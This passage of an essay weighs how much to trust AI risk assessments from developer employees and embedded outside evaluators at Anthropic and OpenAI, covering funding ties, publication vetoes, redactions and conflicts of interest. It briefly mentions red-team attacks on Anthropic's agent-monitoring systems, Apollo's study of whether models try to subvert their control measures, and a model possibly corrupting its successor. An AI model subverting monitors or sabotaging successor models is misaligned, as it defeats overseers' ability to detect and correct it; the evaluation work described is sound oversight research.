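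Company funding is therefore a fair reason for some caution about a favourable drug trial, even if you have no opinion of the drug, but it can't show that any particular trial is wrong.

### From drugs to AI

Nobody can apply medicine's figure of 1.27 to AI risk reports. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that researchers know less about how funding affects even basic science than about how it affects clinical trials, though it calls the existing information "not reassuring".

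Copying Cochrane's method would require many similar safety assessments, some by people with a stake in the developer and some by people without one, but risk reports are few and differ a lot from one another. Money and information also tend to go together in AI, a problem that drug trials mostly avoid. Employees have a salary, often shares, and access to the company's data, while most outsiders have none of these. If employees rate a model as safer than outsiders do, the reason could be what they earn or what they know. A fairer test would be to give employees and outsiders the same evidence and compare their ratings.

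Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice things employees miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These findings don't show that pay had made the companies' own staff careless, because people often overlook faults in their own work even when no money is involved.

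Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. By that standard, an employee with shares can't be an independent assessor of Anthropic, however honest they are. The rule is fair because it applies before anyone knows what the assessor will conclude.

### What assessors may see and publish

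In the same announcement, on 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

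OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover career ties through conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses.

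The table compares these terms with those of two METR projects that began earlier.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive internal data, and interviews with staff | Could redact any non-public information |
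| METR at Anthropic, under the October announcement | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Scoped access for six people over four months | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations, on site for six weeks | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

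A company's right to veto reviews can mislead readers even about the reviews it allows. Suppose assessors write 100 reviews, 20 of them find a serious problem, and companies block half of those 20. Readers will see 90 reviews, of which 89% found nothing serious, though the true figure is 80%. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions to the one review in the table that it could have vetoed. But someone who hears only that a company has never used its veto can't tell whether the company has been tolerant or has had nothing to object to.

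Redaction does less damage if assessors are still allowed to state their conclusions and say that something is missing. Delay can also do damage, because a warning that arrives after a company has released a model is too late to influence the release.

Limits on access can also affect what assessors find. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the means of controlling them, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to answer such questions. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If it could not disclose those limits, readers might take a report that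 found no subversion as good news, even though the assessors might not have been able to look in the right places.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Anyone can compare that promise with the terms that followed, whatever they think about the danger from AI.

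### The evidence METR saw and couldn't publish

METR's study of research speed shows that access can help an assessor, but redaction can keep information from readers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and used them mostly to analyse the data.

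The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

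Access made a difference to the measurement. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump and no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. An outsider with excellent judgment but only the public data could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

Readers of METR's report got only part of this benefit. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions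 hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Mowshowitz says the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's reasons for thinking that nothing obvious would stop progress from speeding up further.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. They are like the homebuyer who hears that Vera expects rates to fall but can't see her figures. If the evidence had been a single clear measurement, readers would have needed only to trust METR to report it honestly.

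Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to make public. That may be right, but a reader who finds the public evidence weak would have to trust METR already to be reassured by evidence they can't see. Most people also hear only the conclusion. AP (2026) summed up the study by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own claim was much less certain and covered only well-specified tasks.

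Anthropic let METR publish the finding, but this is weaker evidence of its candour than the embarrassing admissions in its August report. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because it suggested that the company had reached its own warning threshold. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before.

### Is METR independent?

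In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges wrote the piece in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

Gyges considers the objection about social ties the most serious. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

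Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies, but the tokens it accepts would cost other customers a lot. Some of its other funding has indirect links to Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large source of grants for work on AI, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre from which METR split off. More recently, METR received ten million dollars from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

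The remaining objections are about power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its regulator away.

We can check nearly all of these facts without deciding how dangerous Anthropic's models are, so Gyges isn't begging the question. METR is small and has no legal authority, so it can't force Anthropic to do anything or watch everything the company does. Gyges is right that this makes it a weak check, but it doesn't make METR's published statements unreliable, just as an eyewitness can be reliable without the power to arrest anyone. The risk of losing access matters more to their reliability, because it gives METR a reason to soften what it says.

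The social and financial ties could also bias METR in either direction. Friendship with Anthropic's staff could make it lenient. But the circles around Coefficient Giving worry about AI more than most people do, and the funder's staff recommended many of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could cite the same ties to dismiss METR's study as alarmist. If we don't know which way METR is biased, we have reason to be less sure of its conclusions, but no reason to adjust them up or down.

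Cotra (2026) gives the best answer to Gyges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published nine days later. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can tell which are competent and which are too friendly. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to take its independence on trust, because they could make the difficult judgments themselves. She says that anyone who carefully reads METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face can interpret it about as well as she can.

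This is a good answer because it works even if everything Gyges says about METR's friends and funders is true. Readers who can see the evidence can judge it for themselves. But redaction weakens this answer more than any other. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its study of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. Cotra had acknowledged that companies' secrets would prevent complete openness, but readers of this study again have to judge METR by its ties and past conduct.

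METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that METR is independent. In May METR (2026) publicly faulted Anthropic's February report, and in November it publicly faulted the August report. Suppose an independent assessor would publish criticism this serious in 80% of such reviews, and an assessor anxious to keep its access would do so in 40%. If the two reviews are separate tests, the two criticisms together multiply the odds that METR is independent by four.

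But METR also agreed both times that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. A company is harmed much less by an assessor saying its argument is weak than by one saying its model is too dangerous to use. METR hasn't yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which would come if it thought a model's risk was high and Anthropic wanted to release the model anyway.

METR could more easily withstand losing Anthropic's goodwill if it had plenty of other support. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. This makes the free tokens look less important, but it fully answers Gyges only if the donors have no stake in Anthropic.

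A second assessor with different friends and funders could also look at the redacted evidence. As with the rival schools of doctors, this assessor wouldn't have to be better than METR, as long as the two made unrelated mistakes. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

### Compromised insiders and uninformed outsiders

The fact that a developer pays its own safety staff is a fair reason to discount their reassurances, but a much weaker reason to discount their warnings. People often dismiss the staff because of it. Similarly, Aksel's father was a poor source for the claim that Aksel had played better than Kirsten, but if he had said that Kirsten was better, the listener should have taken him very seriously.

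Suppose employees call a safe model safe 95% of the time, but also call an unsafe model safe 60% of the time because they own shares or are loyal to colleagues. An employee's statement that a model is safe then raises the odds that it is safe by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.60), while a statement that it is unsafe raises the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 8 (0.40 ÷ 0.05). The real figures are unknown, and some warnings may also serve an employee's interests, but pay alone is not a reason to discount both kinds of statement equally.

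Companies and their defenders can dismiss outside critics for not having seen the internal evidence, and sometimes the critics do lack important evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model can miss the most serious problems. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't show. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but readers can check its argument without trusting it.

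A critic's lack of information doesn't make the developer right, though, and how much it matters depends on what the critic has claimed. METR didn't need secret data to notice that an employee who ticked "unlikely" might have meant a 49% chance. The developer also usually decides what outsiders can see. If a company limits an assessor's access and then dismisses the assessor for not having seen enough, the company has created its own reason for distrusting the assessor.

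Someone who fully accepts both dismissals, of insiders for having a stake and of outsiders for lacking information, has nobody left to believe. Sextus made much the same complaint about judges, that the educated had already taken sides and the uneducated couldn't follow the dispute. Embedding assessors in companies is an attempt to avoid this problem by giving outsiders the information without the shares. It may work less well over time, because people who spend years in a company's offices tend to make friends there. Access also doesn't give assessors skill. EconoTimes' October report quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

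Insiders also disagree with one another. When 16 Anthropic staff were surveyed in February, their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, though some of that spread may reflect differences in their work. In September Cotra wrote that some of the industry's researchers and leaders now thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. So some of the people who know a company's models best may reject the official position in its risk report. If employees with similar pay and shares disagree, their pay can't fully explain what either group believes.

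Cotra didn't say what share of staff think this, and the employees who speak publicly may be the most worried. An outside assessor could estimate the share better by surveying a random sample of staff, promising them anonymity and publishing the results. OpenAI's protocols already include discussions with employees.
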